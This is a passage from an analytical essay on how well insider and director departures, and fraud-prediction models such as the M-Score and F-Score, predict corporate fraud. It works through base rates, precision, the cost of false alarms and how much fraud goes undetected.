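Fahlenbrach and colleagues started with exits and looked at the announcements that followed. Yanmin Gao, Jeong-Bon Kim, Desmond Tsang and Haibin Wu, in a study for the *Review of Accounting Studies*, instead started with firms that shareholders had sued for financial fraud. They worked out when the fraud took place and counted the outside directors who left in that period, before the fraud came to light. They compared these firms with firms without fraud in the same industry, of similar size, over the same dates.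 They excluded directors aged 70 or more, as the simplest of the three surprise measures does.

During the fraud period, 19.49% of outside directors left the fraud firms, compared with 12.31% at the comparison firms, according to Alpha Architect's *Go Before the Whistle Blows*, a summary of the study. The gap remained when Gao and colleagues matched firms on predicted probability of fraud instead of size. Directors were more likely to leave when the fraud was worse, as measured by invented transactions, larger eventual settlements or longer duration. Women and directors with larger shareholdings were also more likely to leave.

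Dividing the two rates gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The sample is matched, so it can't be used to estimate a base rate, but the share of firm-years followed by a class action, 3.78%, can serve as a stand-in. Of 1,000 outside directors, about 38 would then be at firms with a fraud in progress, and 7 of them would leave. Of the other 962, 118 would leave. Precision, the share of departures that are from firms with a fraud in progress, would be about 6%. Frauds often last more than a year, so the share of firms with one in progress may well be higher than 3.78%. At 8%, precision would be 12%.

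These rates are per director, but someone watching a company usually reacts when any director leaves. On a board with seven outside directors who leave independently of one another, at least one would leave at 78% of the fraud firms and 60% of the clean ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, about the same as for surprise exits. For two or more exits, it would be about 2, but only if the exits were independent.

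The two rates also allow an estimate of how many exits from fraud firms were related to the fraud. If 12.31% of directors would have left anyway, the fraud accounts for the remaining 7.18 points, or 37% of the departures. So most of the directors under 70 who left early would probably have left anyway, even at firms where fraud was later alleged in court. About 80% of the outside directors at these firms stayed.

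Tsang takes the excess as a sign that some directors knew about the fraud. He told Jezer-Morton, in *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle*, that instead of fixing the problem they "would just elect to walk away". He adds that the researchers did not interview any directors about their motives. The finding that worse frauds have more exits does support him, since a vacancy on the board would not obviously lead a firm to invent transactions. But a firm with a large fraud may also have bad management, long meetings and quarrels, which drive away directors who don't know about the fraud.

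### Exits before the misstatement begins

The audit committee is the part of the board that oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, so its members are best placed to notice a misstatement. Liu, Huang and Huang (2025), in *More than solely reactive*, compared audit committee exits at restating and non-restating firms between 2004 and 2020. Committee members at the restating firms were significantly more likely to leave in each of four periods: before the misstatement occurred, while it was occurring, during the investigation, and after the announcement.

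A significant difference does not determine a likelihood ratio, as the example of 100,000 firms showed, so this result cannot go into the same table as the others. It is useful because of its timing, since there is no misstatement to discover in the first period. Liu and colleagues interpret the exits as anticipatory, meaning that directors who leave then may have sensed weak controls or an aggressive chief executive. The pattern fits the vacancy account just as well, in which losing an experienced committee member makes the later misstatement easier. It also fits the possibility that badly run firms both lose more directors and misstate their accounts more often.

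In a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, Zhang found that outside directors left at a higher rate only before a firm's noncompliance, not after it. Zhang takes this as evidence that outside directors leave before anyone can involve them in the wrongdoing.

The date of an exit is poor evidence of when misconduct occurs. If turnover on the audit committee is high before, during and after a misstatement, an observer who sees a resignation cannot tell which period the firm is in. If the resignation comes before the misstatement, an immediate inspection of the accounts would find nothing wrong, and the observer would record a false alarm at a firm that later misstated.

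### Finance chiefs

Finance chiefs know more than any outside director, so their exits should be more informative. The available figures, however, combine exits that could warn an outsider with exits that come too late. According to Audit Analytics' *CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements*, about 24% of companies lose their finance chief or auditor in a typical year, compared with about 37% of companies that file a restatement. The increase among finance chiefs comes mainly from resignations, not dismissals.

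By the formula for precision in the previous section, a company that loses one or the other is 37/24, or about 1.5, times as likely to be restating as a company picked at random. Restating companies have such a departure about 1.6 times as often as non-restating companies. The 264 restatements a year in the US government's database would be about 3.8% of 7,000 listed companies, so roughly 6% of companies with such a departure would be restating. Many of those restatements would correct honest errors.

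That ratio overstates how much warning an exit gives, because it counts departures both before and after the filing. Li-Lin Liu's *Consequences of financial restatements for auditors and top executives* (2007) found that announcing a restatement significantly raised the chance that the chief financial officer would leave, even after controlling for changes of chief executive. This was true of voluntary exits as well as forced ones, so the label "resigned" does not distinguish people who left before the news from those who left because of it. If half of the 13-point gap between 24% and 37% came from exits after the announcement (an invented share, for illustration), the ratio for someone watching beforehand would drop from 1.5 to 1.3.

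## Precision in fraud-prediction models that count turnover

An insider's exit alone has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2 to 1.6. Turnover might be more useful in a fraud-prediction model, which combines many weak signals into one score. Researchers have tested this and found that executive turnover added nothing measurable, while changes of auditor did somewhat better. The best-known models include neither executive turnover nor changes of auditor.

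### How a model scores a firm

The M-Score, which the accounting professor Messod Daniel Beneish devised in the late 1990s, is one of the oldest models still in use. It takes eight ratios from a company's published accounts, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, gives the formula:

score = −4.840 + 0.920 × receivables + 0.528 × gross margin + 0.404 × asset quality + 0.892 × sales growth + 0.115 × depreciation − 0.172 × overheads + 4.679 × accruals − 0.327 × leverage

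Seven of the inputs are indexes that compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth, accruals, is roughly the part of profit not yet received as cash, as a share of total assets. Beneish estimated the weights by comparing known manipulators with 2,332 other firms from the same industries and years.

The model flags any firm that scores above −1.78. A firm with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48. Wirecard, the German payments company whose shares collapsed in June 2020, scored −1.16 on its 2017 accounts, so the model flagged it. Sales growth of 45% added 0.40 to its score, and accruals equal to 20% of its assets added 0.94.

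A standard bell curve turns each score into a probability. For Wirecard it was 12.3%, which Beneish describes as an odds ratio of 17.8 to 1, but 17.8 is the ratio of that probability to the base rate of 0.69%. At the cutoff of −1.78 the probability is only 3.8%, so by the model's own estimate a flagged firm may have a 96% chance of being clean. The model also misses some frauds. WorldCom scored −2.65 on its 2001 accounts, and the British contractor Carillion scored −2.11 for 2016.

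Dechow and colleagues built the F-Score from their collection of SEC cases. Its simplest version uses only the main financial statements, and later versions add leases, staff numbers and share-market data. About 20% of public firms score above 1.4, compared with over 50% of misstating firms, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 2.5. At the rough base rate of 0.6% a year for SEC accounting cases, about 1.5% of firms scoring above 1.4 would be misstating their accounts.

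A researcher would add turnover to either model as a variable that equals 1 if the chief executive left recently and 0 if not, or that counts the executives who left. The researcher then estimates the variable's weight from the data, and usually drops the variable if the weight is close to zero or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Turnover as a candidate variable

Skousen's 2004 doctoral thesis at Oklahoma State University, *An Empirical Investigation of the Relevance and Predictive Ability*, tested the AICPA's list of fraud risk factors, including the turnover entry that the PCAOB later adopted. Skousen found 86 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud between 1992 and 2001 and for which he could get the necessary filings. He paired each with a clean company of similar size, in the same or a related industry, over the same period, and measured 41 variables, three of them for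 turnover.

| | Fraud firms | Clean firms |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who left in the two years before the fraud (average) | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Firms whose chief executive left in those two years | 18 of 86 | 16 of 86 |
| Firms that changed auditor in those two years | 10 of 86 | 8 of 86 |
| Audit committee members independent of the firm (average) | 68% | 88% |
| Shares held by managers who each own over 5% (average) | 32% | 21% |

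The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from Skousen's rounded averages. None of the three turnover differences is statistically significant, but the differences in the last two rows are clear. Skousen chose the best set of variables with a stepwise procedure, which adds and removes variables according to their significance. The procedure kept the last two variables in the table, along with total insider ownership and whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and rejected all three measures of turnover.

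The sample is too small to rule out a modest link. The likelihood ratio for a chief executive's exit is 18/16, or about 1.1, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.1. That range includes both no predictive value and a stronger signal than any in the larger studies of directors. Skousen also counted only exits from before the fraud began, so his variables test the auditing standard's idea that turnover creates an opportunity for fraud, not whether insiders leave once a fraud is under way.

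Skousen had his own reason to doubt the standard. He thought high executive turnover might mean management had less power to commit fraud, since a long-serving chief executive can dominate a company. In his regression with nearly all the variables, the count of departing executives does have a negative weight (−0.26) and the chief executive's exit a positive one (0.37), but neither is significant. A departing chief executive presumably counts in both variables, so the two effects largely cancel, leaving a combined odds ratio of about 1.1.

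Adding more variables made the predictions worse. When Skousen tested the model with all 41 variables on the same firms he had used to build it, it caught 77% of the frauds and flagged 19% of the clean firms. When he cross-validated it, predicting each firm with a model rebuilt from all the others, it caught only 56% of the frauds and flagged 35% of the clean firms. The four-variable model did better on the same test, catching 65% and flagging 28%. With 172 firms and 41 variables, a model can fit quirks of particular companies that don't recur elsewhere.

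Auditor turnover has a better record. Perols, in *Financial Statement Fraud Detection* (2011), compared six statistical and machine-learning methods under different assumptions about the cost of errors and the ratio of fraudulent to clean firms. The methods consistently selected only six of the 42 predictors he examined, including auditor turnover. Dechow and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Ettredge and three co-authors, who matched 169 firms from SEC cases to clean ones and found that a change of auditor helped predict misstatements.

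An auditor is an outside firm, so a change of auditor isn't an insider's exit. It is also hard to interpret, because the old auditor may have left over a dispute, or the new one may not yet know the company well enough to spot a problem. Skousen cites earlier research showing that many frauds happen in an auditor's first two years, and another study that found no significant relationship.

The leading models leave out turnover for a practical reason. Dechow and colleagues excluded governance variables because the data existed only for limited samples or had to be collected by hand, and they wanted a score that anyone could calculate for any company. The closest measure to departures in their F-Score is an abnormal fall in staff numbers relative to assets, which they found useful. Because it covers the whole workforce, it may not change when a finance chief leaves, and it can fall when a company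 cuts a tenth of its staff but loses no senior insiders.

More recent models mostly rely on further analysis of the accounts. *Catch me if you can* (Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues, 2025) combines the F-Score with a test based on Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented or adjusted figures tend to break this pattern. The combined score does not include turnover.

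Adding exits to a model would probably improve its precision only slightly. A model that catches 70% of frauds and flags 40% of clean firms has a likelihood ratio of 1.75. At a base rate of 0.6%, 1.0% of the firms it flags are frauds. If surprise departures, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1.4, were independent of everything else in the model, that proportion would rise to between 1.3% and 1.5% among flagged firms with such an exit. But exits are related to poor performance, which the models already measure, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

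### From 70% precision to 2.3%

Skousen's four-variable model flagged 56 of the 86 fraud firms and 24 of the 86 clean ones, so its precision in the sample is 56/80, or 70%. As with any matched sample, that figure would hold for companies in general only if half of them were frauds.

The table compares an evenly split sample with a base rate of 1%, for a model with 70% recall and a 30% false positive rate:

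| | Frauds flagged | Clean firms flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frauds, 100 clean firms | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 100 frauds, 9,900 clean firms | 70 | 2,970 | 2.3% |

If 1% of the firms in Skousen's sample were frauds, there would be 8,514 clean firms alongside the 86 frauds. The model would flag about 2,376 of the clean firms and 56 of the frauds, again a precision of 2.3%.

Matching also inflates the probabilities a regression gives for individual firms. Skousen calculates that, with the other variables at their average, a firm whose chief executive also chairs the board has a 47% probability of being in the fraud group, compared with 30% for other firms. Adjusting these figures to a base rate of 1% requires converting each probability to odds and multiplying by 1/99, which replaces the sample's even odds with the population's. The probabilities become 0.9% and 0.4%, so the firm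 with the combined role is still about twice as likely to be a fraud, but very unlikely to be one.

A harder problem to correct is that the 28% false positive rate applies to clean firms that resemble frauds in size and industry. The rate among clean firms in general could be higher or lower. Dechow and colleagues chose not to match their sample partly because matching makes it hard to work out the error rates that users will face.

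Skousen's 65% and 28% probably make his model look somewhat better than it is, too. He chose the four variables using all 172 firms before cross-validating the model, so each firm he left out had already influenced the choice. Since his sample ended, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has required listed companies to have independent audit committees, so audit committee independence is now the same at nearly every firm and can't separate frauds from clean companies.

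Researchers often summarise a model by its *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud firm a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020) reports an average AUC of 0.78 on firms not used to build the model. This is a respectable score, but AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. It would be the same whether frauds were half of all firms or one in a thousand, so it can't show how many of the flagged firms are frauds.

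### A claim of 90% accuracy

*Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) describes a model for forecasting misreporting before it starts. The model looks for a steady increase in deviations from Benford's law in quarterly accounts, on the theory that managers begin with small, legal adjustments and gradually move to illegal ones. In a hold-out sample of firms not used to build the model, it "correctly" forecast 90.58% of misreporting firms one year in advance. *Predicting Fraud before it Happens* (Horton, 2026) makes a similar case for giving investors, auditors and boards years of warning.

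The 90.58% is recall. On the same hold-out test, the model has a precision of 36.29% and correctly classifies 69.99% of the clean firms and 73.24% of all firms (its overall accuracy). These figures can be used to calculate how common misreporting was in the test data.

Call the share of misreporting firms *x*. The model wrongly flags 30.01% of the clean firms, which is 0.3001 × (1 − *x*) of the whole sample. With a precision of 36.29%, there are 0.3629/0.6371 = 0.57 correct flags for every wrong one, so correct flags make up 0.171 × (1 − *x*) of the sample. Add the clean firms that the model cleared, and the total must equal the accuracy:

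0.171 × (1 − *x*) + 0.6999 × (1 − *x*) = 0.7324

This gives *x* = 0.16, so about 16% of the firms in the hold-out sample misreported. Calling every firm clean would have been 84% accurate, compared with 73% for the model. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events because a model can score well by never predicting them.

The model flags about 90% of misreporting firms and 30% of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 3, higher than that of any exit signal. At a base rate of 1%, though, its precision would be about 3% instead of 36%.

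The 16% base rate may be realistic. The definition of misreporting includes restatements and class actions as well as SEC cases, the data run from 1961 to 2020, and the model forecasts misreporting at any point in the future. Over several decades, one firm in six might well meet that definition. But a board or an investor usually wants to know about the next year or two, when the base rate is much lower.

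The model had flagged HP Inc. since late 2010, years before the company overstated its revenue and inventory from 2015 to 2016. The study counts this as a success that left four years for prevention. Until 2015, though, the flag would have looked like a false alarm, as a resignation does when it comes before a misstatement.

Models based on Benford's law have a problem similar to that of ordinary turnover. A company that changes how it values inventory for a legitimate reason produces the same deviation from the law as one that cheats, and *Prevention is Better than Cure* argues that earlier models mistook such changes for fraud. It cites false positive rates of 43% for one of these models and 59% for another, the combined score of Chakrabarty and colleagues. It proposes looking for a deviation that keeps growing.

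A common base rate makes the signals easier to compare. The last column below uses 1% throughout.

| Signal or model | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision in its own data | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise exit of an independent director | 16% | 13% | 1.2 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Skousen, all 41 variables | 56% | 35% | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| Skousen, four variables | 65% | 28% | 2.3 | 70% | 2.3% |
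| F-Score above 1.4 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | about 1.5% | 2.5% |
| *Prevention is Better than Cure* | 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 36% | 3.0% |

Precision in the fifth column ranges from 1.5% to 70%, almost entirely because the base rates differ. With equal base rates, it ranges from 1.2% to 3.0%. The ranking is approximate because the definition of misconduct differs from row to row. The first row is based on restatements in the 12 months after an exit.

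Newer techniques still have low precision. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* concludes that this "significantly limits" the practical value of such models to regulators, investors and auditors. It also finds that older methods such as logistic regression often have higher recall. Perols also found that logistic regression performed well compared with more complex methods.

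### When a weak signal is worth acting on

Whether a low-precision signal is worth acting on depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the benefit of detecting misconduct.

Suppose an investigator can look into a flagged firm. If the firm is committing fraud, she gains a benefit B, and if it is clean, she bears a cost C. Where *p* is the probability of fraud given the signal, her expected gain is *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C. This is positive when

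*p* / (1 − *p*) > C / B

Someone using the signal should act when the odds of misconduct, given the signal, exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the benefit of a catch. Frauds that the signal misses don't affect this threshold, because they would have been missed without the signal too. By Bayes' rule, the odds given the signal equal the base odds times the likelihood ratio, so a weak signal can be enough if the base rate is high or the loss from a false alarm is small.

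Similarly, the M-Score's cutoff flags firms at a probability of 3.8%, or odds of about 1 to 26, which makes sense for someone willing to accept 26 false alarms for one catch.

Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, applied this reasoning to seven fraud-prediction models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false positives for every true one. Beneish's data covered about 136,000 clean observations and about 310 fraud firms from 1979 to 2016. With those numbers, a model that catches 70% of the frauds and flags 40% of the clean observations would find 217 frauds among 54,617 flags, or about 251 false positives for each fraud caught.

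The model is a better signal than a surprise exit, with a likelihood ratio of 1.75 compared with 1.2 to 1.4. The exit has fewer false alarms for each correct prediction, about 51 per restatement, because restatements for irregularities are several times as common as the frauds in Beneish's data.

The results differed for auditors, investors and regulators. For auditors, all seven models cost more than they were worth, even among firms where misreporting was more likely. Beneish estimates that an auditor gains $156 million on average from catching a fraud and loses $1.2 million on average from a false alarm, which is far more than the cost of the few extra hours that an ordinary risk factor might require. To break even, a model therefore has to catch at least one fraud for every 130 false alarms, but the model above catches only one for every 251. In total, its false alarms would cost about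 $65 billion, while the frauds it caught would be worth about $34 billion.

The averages depend heavily on a few huge frauds. The median benefit is $6.5 million and the median cost is $0.3 million, so in a typical case the odds of fraud would have to be better than 1 to 22 for the expected benefit to exceed the expected cost.

Whether a model is worth using also depends on the base rate. Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, where Beneish works, illustrates the paper with 10,000 firms, of which 60 are frauds. A model with the same error rates catches 42 of the frauds and flags 3,976 clean firms, about 95 false alarms per catch. At the average costs above, this model would be worthwhile for auditors, since its benefits of $6.6 billion exceed its costs of $4.8 billion. The base rate in this example is 0.6%, compared with about 0.2% in Beneish's counts. Those counts may exaggerate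 how rare fraud is, because they count each fraud firm once but clean firms in every year. Beneish and Vorst still found the models too costly among higher-risk firms, so the costs or benefits in those groups presumably differ from the overall averages.

Beneish, who consulted for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, told the Kelley School that audit firms' lawyers were reluctant to use such models because false positives could lead to litigation. He tried to improve the M-Score for auditors but failed, because each gain in recall brought more false positives.

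The M-Score was worth using for investors, and so was the F-Score at a higher cutoff. Raising a cutoff catches fewer frauds, but false alarms can fall faster than catches. In a conference version of the paper, Beneish and Vorst (2021) find that the other models paid off for investors only among firms at extreme risk of misreporting. The M-Score is Beneish's own model, so he has an interest in a comparison that favours it, although he and Vorst also find it too costly for auditors.

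For regulators, several models were worth using. A regulator can open only so many investigations, which limits how many clean firms it can wrongly pursue. It can start with the highest scores instead of investigating all 54,617 flagged cases. The harm to a wrongly suspected firm is also fairly small. Outsiders may learn of an investigation when the SEC refuses a request for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Beneish and Vorst found the resulting loss in market value relatively low.

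Under the cost rule, a surprise exit alone should rarely change a decision. The odds of a restatement for irregularities in the next 12 months are about 1 to 65 without a surprise exit and about 1 to 51 with one. An investigator who values a catch at 100 times the cost of a false alarm should look into every firm, and one who values it at 30 times should look into none. The exit affects the decision only if the ratio is between 51 and 65.

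That range applies when the exit is all she has to go on. If she already puts the chance of misconduct at 20%, the exit raises the odds to about 1 to 3. Those odds could easily justify reading the company's filings or calling a former employee, which wastes little effort if the firm is clean. But if accusing a clean firm does as much harm as exposing a guilty one does good, publishing an accusation requires better than even odds, and 1 to 3 is well below that.

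## Misconduct that is never detected

Researchers count a firm as clean if nobody has found misconduct there, so every precision figure above may be too low. Some of the surprise exits counted as false positives may have been at firms with undetected fraud. A director who resigns without explanation may know about misconduct that regulators never discover. This is a serious problem because most corporate fraud probably goes undetected.

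### The Arthur Andersen experiment

The detected cases are the product of two unknowns:

rate of detected fraud = rate of fraud × share of frauds detected

Data on detected cases don't show what share of misconduct is detected. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) estimates that share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed US companies. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for existing problems because they might be blamed for missing them. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds. If Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, any higher rate of fraud discovered among them must be due to the extra scrutiny.

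The published version of the study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counts only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frauds surface at 2% of the other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients. If the new scrutiny caught every fraud and the true rate was the same in both groups, that rate was 6%, and normal scrutiny finds a third of frauds.

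| Type of misconduct | Estimated detection share | Large companies caught, average year | Large companies committing it, average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 13.5% | 41% |
| Securities class action | 47% | 3.4% | 10% |
| SEC accounting case | 52% | 2.6% | 8% |

The last column divides the caught share by 33%, which Dyck, Morse and Zingales give as their best estimate of the detection rate (95% range 24% to 45%). That estimate pools restatements with frauds that an auditor exposed, which give 29% on their own, because a new auditor is most likely to notice those two kinds. Their main figure for prevalence is the 10% for securities fraud, with a range of 7% to 14%. They don't claim that 41% of companies commit serious misconduct, because many restatements are inconsequential.

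The 2014 draft of *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* estimated that a quarter of corporate fraud was detected and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud. In the 2021 version, these estimates were a third and 11%.

The method works only if Andersen's clients were ordinary companies. Before the collapse, they looked no worse than other auditors' clients on eight measures of misconduct, including the M-Score and the F-Score. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, frauds surfaced at about the same rate in both groups.

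The method also assumes that the new scrutiny caught every fraud. If it missed some, the true detection share is below a third, and hidden fraud is more common than the method estimates. But the method could overstate hidden fraud if the scrutiny produced more allegations against honest companies. A nervous new auditor may have reversed borderline judgements that another auditor would have accepted, and lawyers may have sued former Andersen clients more readily.

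### Counting the hidden frauds

Suppose that a third of frauds are detected, whether or not an insider left. Counting the undetected frauds triples the number of true hits among the 131 firm-years in every 1,000 with a surprise exit, from 2.5 to 7.5, and raises precision from 1.9% to 5.8%. It also triples the number of frauds among the 869 firm-years without a surprise exit, from 13.2 to 39.6. The likelihood ratio rises by only about 0.01, because moving five firm-years out of the clean group barely changes the false positive rate.

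Other researchers have found that a much smaller share of misconduct is detected. Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2018), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, studied the backdating of stock options, in which a company pretends that it granted options on an earlier day when its share price was low. Researchers can identify backdating statistically, without an admission from the company, because the grant dates fall on low prices too often to be luck. Of the firms with a 95% probability of having misstated their earnings this way, only 11.5% ever restated them. Curtis and colleagues think most other misreporting is easier to conceal.

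*How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) estimates a 13.91% chance of detection over five years, using a model of how chief executives weigh the gains from misstating earnings against the risk of being caught. The lowest figure is from *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that 22.3% of listed firms misrepresent their finances in an average year, and that regulators eventually sanction 3.5% of the firms that start. The 22.3% and 3.5% estimates both depend on a prediction model trained on enforcement cases. A test of precision would presumably count many of the firms this model treats as hidden offenders as false positives.

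The table applies several detection shares to the surprise-exit data, on the assumption that detection is equally likely with and without an exit.

| Share of frauds detected | Fraud rate after a surprise exit (precision) | Fraud rate without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| 33% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 1.2 |
| 11.5% | 17% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 3.5% | 55% | 43% | 1.5 |

The last two rows go beyond the evidence, since they apply shares for backdating and regulatory sanctions to restatements for irregularities. They still show that hidden fraud can make precision high only if fraud is common among firms generally, in which case a firm whose directors all stayed is nearly as suspect as one that lost a director.

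The correction matters more for Gao and colleagues' comparison of outside directors at fraud firms and at similar clean ones. If 10% of companies are committing fraud at any time, rather than the 3.78% used before, precision rises from 6% to about 15%. Some of the comparison firms would also be undetected frauds. If their directors left as often as directors at the known fraud firms, the departure rate at clean firms would be about 11.8% instead of 12.3%, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.58 to 1.65.

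For fraud-prediction models, tripling the number of frauds would cut false alarms from 251 to about 83 for each fraud caught. That is under the auditors' break-even point of 130, but an auditor presumably gains much less from exposing a fraud that would otherwise never have surfaced.

### Exits that attract scrutiny

The calculations so far assume that investigators are equally likely to find a fraud with or without an exit. Andersen's collapse is a reason to doubt this. If the study's assumptions hold, Andersen's former clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, yet restatements surfaced among them at almost three times the usual rate. Someone using the loss of an auditor as a red flag in 2002 would have found a strong link with misconduct, although the loss was really linked to detection. This may also partly explain why auditor turnover has done better than executive turnover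 in prediction models.

A director's resignation draws far less attention than the Enron scandal did, but it wouldn't need to draw much. The observed link between exits and fraud combines two ratios:

observed ratio = true ratio × (detection share after an exit / detection share without one)

Restatements are 1.26 times as common after a surprise exit as without one (1.92% against 1.52%). If investigators found 41% of frauds at firms with a surprise exit and 32% at the rest, the average detection rate would still be a third, but the difference in detection would explain the whole link. Exits would then carry no information about fraud, and there would be 6.2 true hits among the 131, exactly as many as expected by chance.

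The backdating scandal offers the most direct evidence of such a gap, because nearly all the firms in the sample had misreported. Curtis and colleagues found that firms were more likely to restate if they had changed finance chiefs between the backdating and the scandal, but a change of chief executive made no such difference. A new finance chief may find it easier to correct false accounts than the person who signed them would, although at firms that restated, even executives who arrived after the backdating ended faced career penalties. In a database of restatements, the old finance chief's departure would look like a warning of misreporting, even though firms that kept their finance chief and did not restate had misreported too.

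The firms that restated also had more finance chief turnover in years unconnected with the scandal, after controlling for other causes of turnover. Curtis and colleagues attribute this to some firms being more open, because independent boards and other pressures bring out bad news even when it hurts management. Exits and restatements can therefore occur together at these firms even if neither causes the other, which produces the same bias.

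Evidence from regulators is harder to interpret. *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud* reports that, among firms that restated their earnings between 1996 and 1999, those that changed chief executive were more likely to face an SEC accounting case afterwards. The study takes the SEC cases as a sign of fraud, but the SEC may also have looked harder at firms whose chief executive had left. Another possibility is that severe restatements lead to the chief executive's departure and also draw the SEC's attention. The study did find that turnover was more likely after severe restatements.

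In *How Auditors Respond to Resignations of Supervisory Board Members*, Liu and Zhu (2025) found that audit fees in China rose with resignations from companies' supervisory boards, which monitor management, between 2009 and 2020. They conclude that auditors treat a resignation as a sign of risk. A higher fee may pay for more checking, which would uncover more misconduct, or it may only compensate the auditor for the risk. At German companies, however, Svenja Hillebrandt and Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel found that fees rose and audit quality fell after the chair of the audit committee changed, according to Board Agenda.

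An exit can also reduce scrutiny. *Financial Restatements, Audit Fees, and the Moderating Effect of CFO Turnover* found that firms that had restated their 2003 accounts paid higher audit fees than matched firms, but the increase was smaller if they had replaced the finance chief. Auditors may have thought the change had fixed the problem. A resignation may prompt a reporter to start asking questions, but it can also remove an insider who might have reported the fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), employees brought 17% of cases to light, and the media and regulators from outside the financial markets 13% each.

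If exits make frauds harder to find, the data understate how strongly exits predict fraud. For example, if investigators found 25% of frauds after a surprise exit and 36% otherwise, again averaging a third, the 131 flagged firm-years would contain 10 frauds, for a precision of 7.7% and a likelihood ratio of 1.7. No study cited here separately measures the share of frauds detected at firms with and without exits, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The backdating evidence suggests that exits make detection more likely, at least when finance chiefs leave.

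### Separating the fraud from its discovery

Economists have tried to estimate commission and detection separately from the same data. Wang (2013), in *Corporate Securities Fraud*, gives each firm two hidden scores, one for its tendency to commit fraud and one for its exposure to detection. Each score is a weighted sum of the firm's characteristics plus a random element, and the two random elements may be correlated. A fraud appears in the data only when both scores are above zero. Wang uses a *bivariate probit with partial observability* to estimate the weights that best explain which firms get caught.

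Separating the probability of fraud from the probability of detection matters because a characteristic can raise one and lower the other, as Wang (2005) showed in *Securities Fraud*. If exits made fraud 50% more common and cut the share detected by a third, the two effects would cancel (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and detected fraud would show no link with exits. Skousen's null result for executive turnover could in principle reflect such a cancellation. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* (Barton, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) applies a method for separating the two probabilities to three earlier restatement studies and recommends it for future ones.

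The method requires at least one characteristic that affects only commission or only detection. An industry slump might qualify if it exposes old frauds but came too late to influence anyone's decision to commit them. Without such a characteristic, researchers can't distinguish rare fraud that investigators usually catch from common fraud that they usually miss. An insider's exit doesn't qualify because it may affect both, making fraud easier to commit by weakening oversight and easier to detect by alerting journalists.

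Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested this kind of model on 2,000 simulated firms. It was accurate when the simulated world matched its equations and badly wrong when the relationships were curved. Their own method assumes what share of misconduct is detected, lets that share vary with the firm's characteristics, and checks how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. For SEC cases from 2004 to 2010, they assumed that 30% of misconduct is detected on average, and that the company with the most press coverage is about six times as likely to be caught as one with no coverage. They concluded that no more than 15% of firms commit accounting misconduct.

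Only 0.5% of the firm-years in Hahn and colleagues' data led to an SEC case, and dividing that by a 30% detection rate gives 1.7%. Their ceiling is higher partly because they let detection vary between firms, so a case at a company that hardly anyone watches implies many more that nobody found. Their result agrees with an early estimate from the Andersen study, but they don't treat this as independent confirmation, because "there is only so much information in the available data" and similar assumptions about detection will lead to similar answers.

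All these methods assume that every detected case is real. That is reasonable for SEC cases and doubtful for class actions.

### Which results survive

Most surprise exits still happen at clean firms after either correction. If investigators detect a third of irregularities, 92% to 95% of surprise exits are at clean firms, whether exits raise or lower detection by the amounts tried above. Assuming exits don't affect detection, investigators would have to find fewer than 4% of irregularities for half of surprise exits to be at firms that have them. About 40% of firms without a surprise exit would then have irregularities too, which would be a reason to suspect companies in general.

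The likelihood ratio of 1.2 is less certain because it measures the link between exits and *detected* irregularities. With modest differences in detection, the ratio for all irregularities, detected or not, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.7. Even at 1.7, an investigator who already puts the chance of misconduct at 20% would raise it only to 30%.

Because most frauds stay hidden, a company's clean record doesn't prove that a director left for innocent reasons. But the amount of hidden fraud isn't evidence against a company that has lost a director, because it applies just as much to companies where everyone stayed.

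## Telling suspicious departures from ordinary ones

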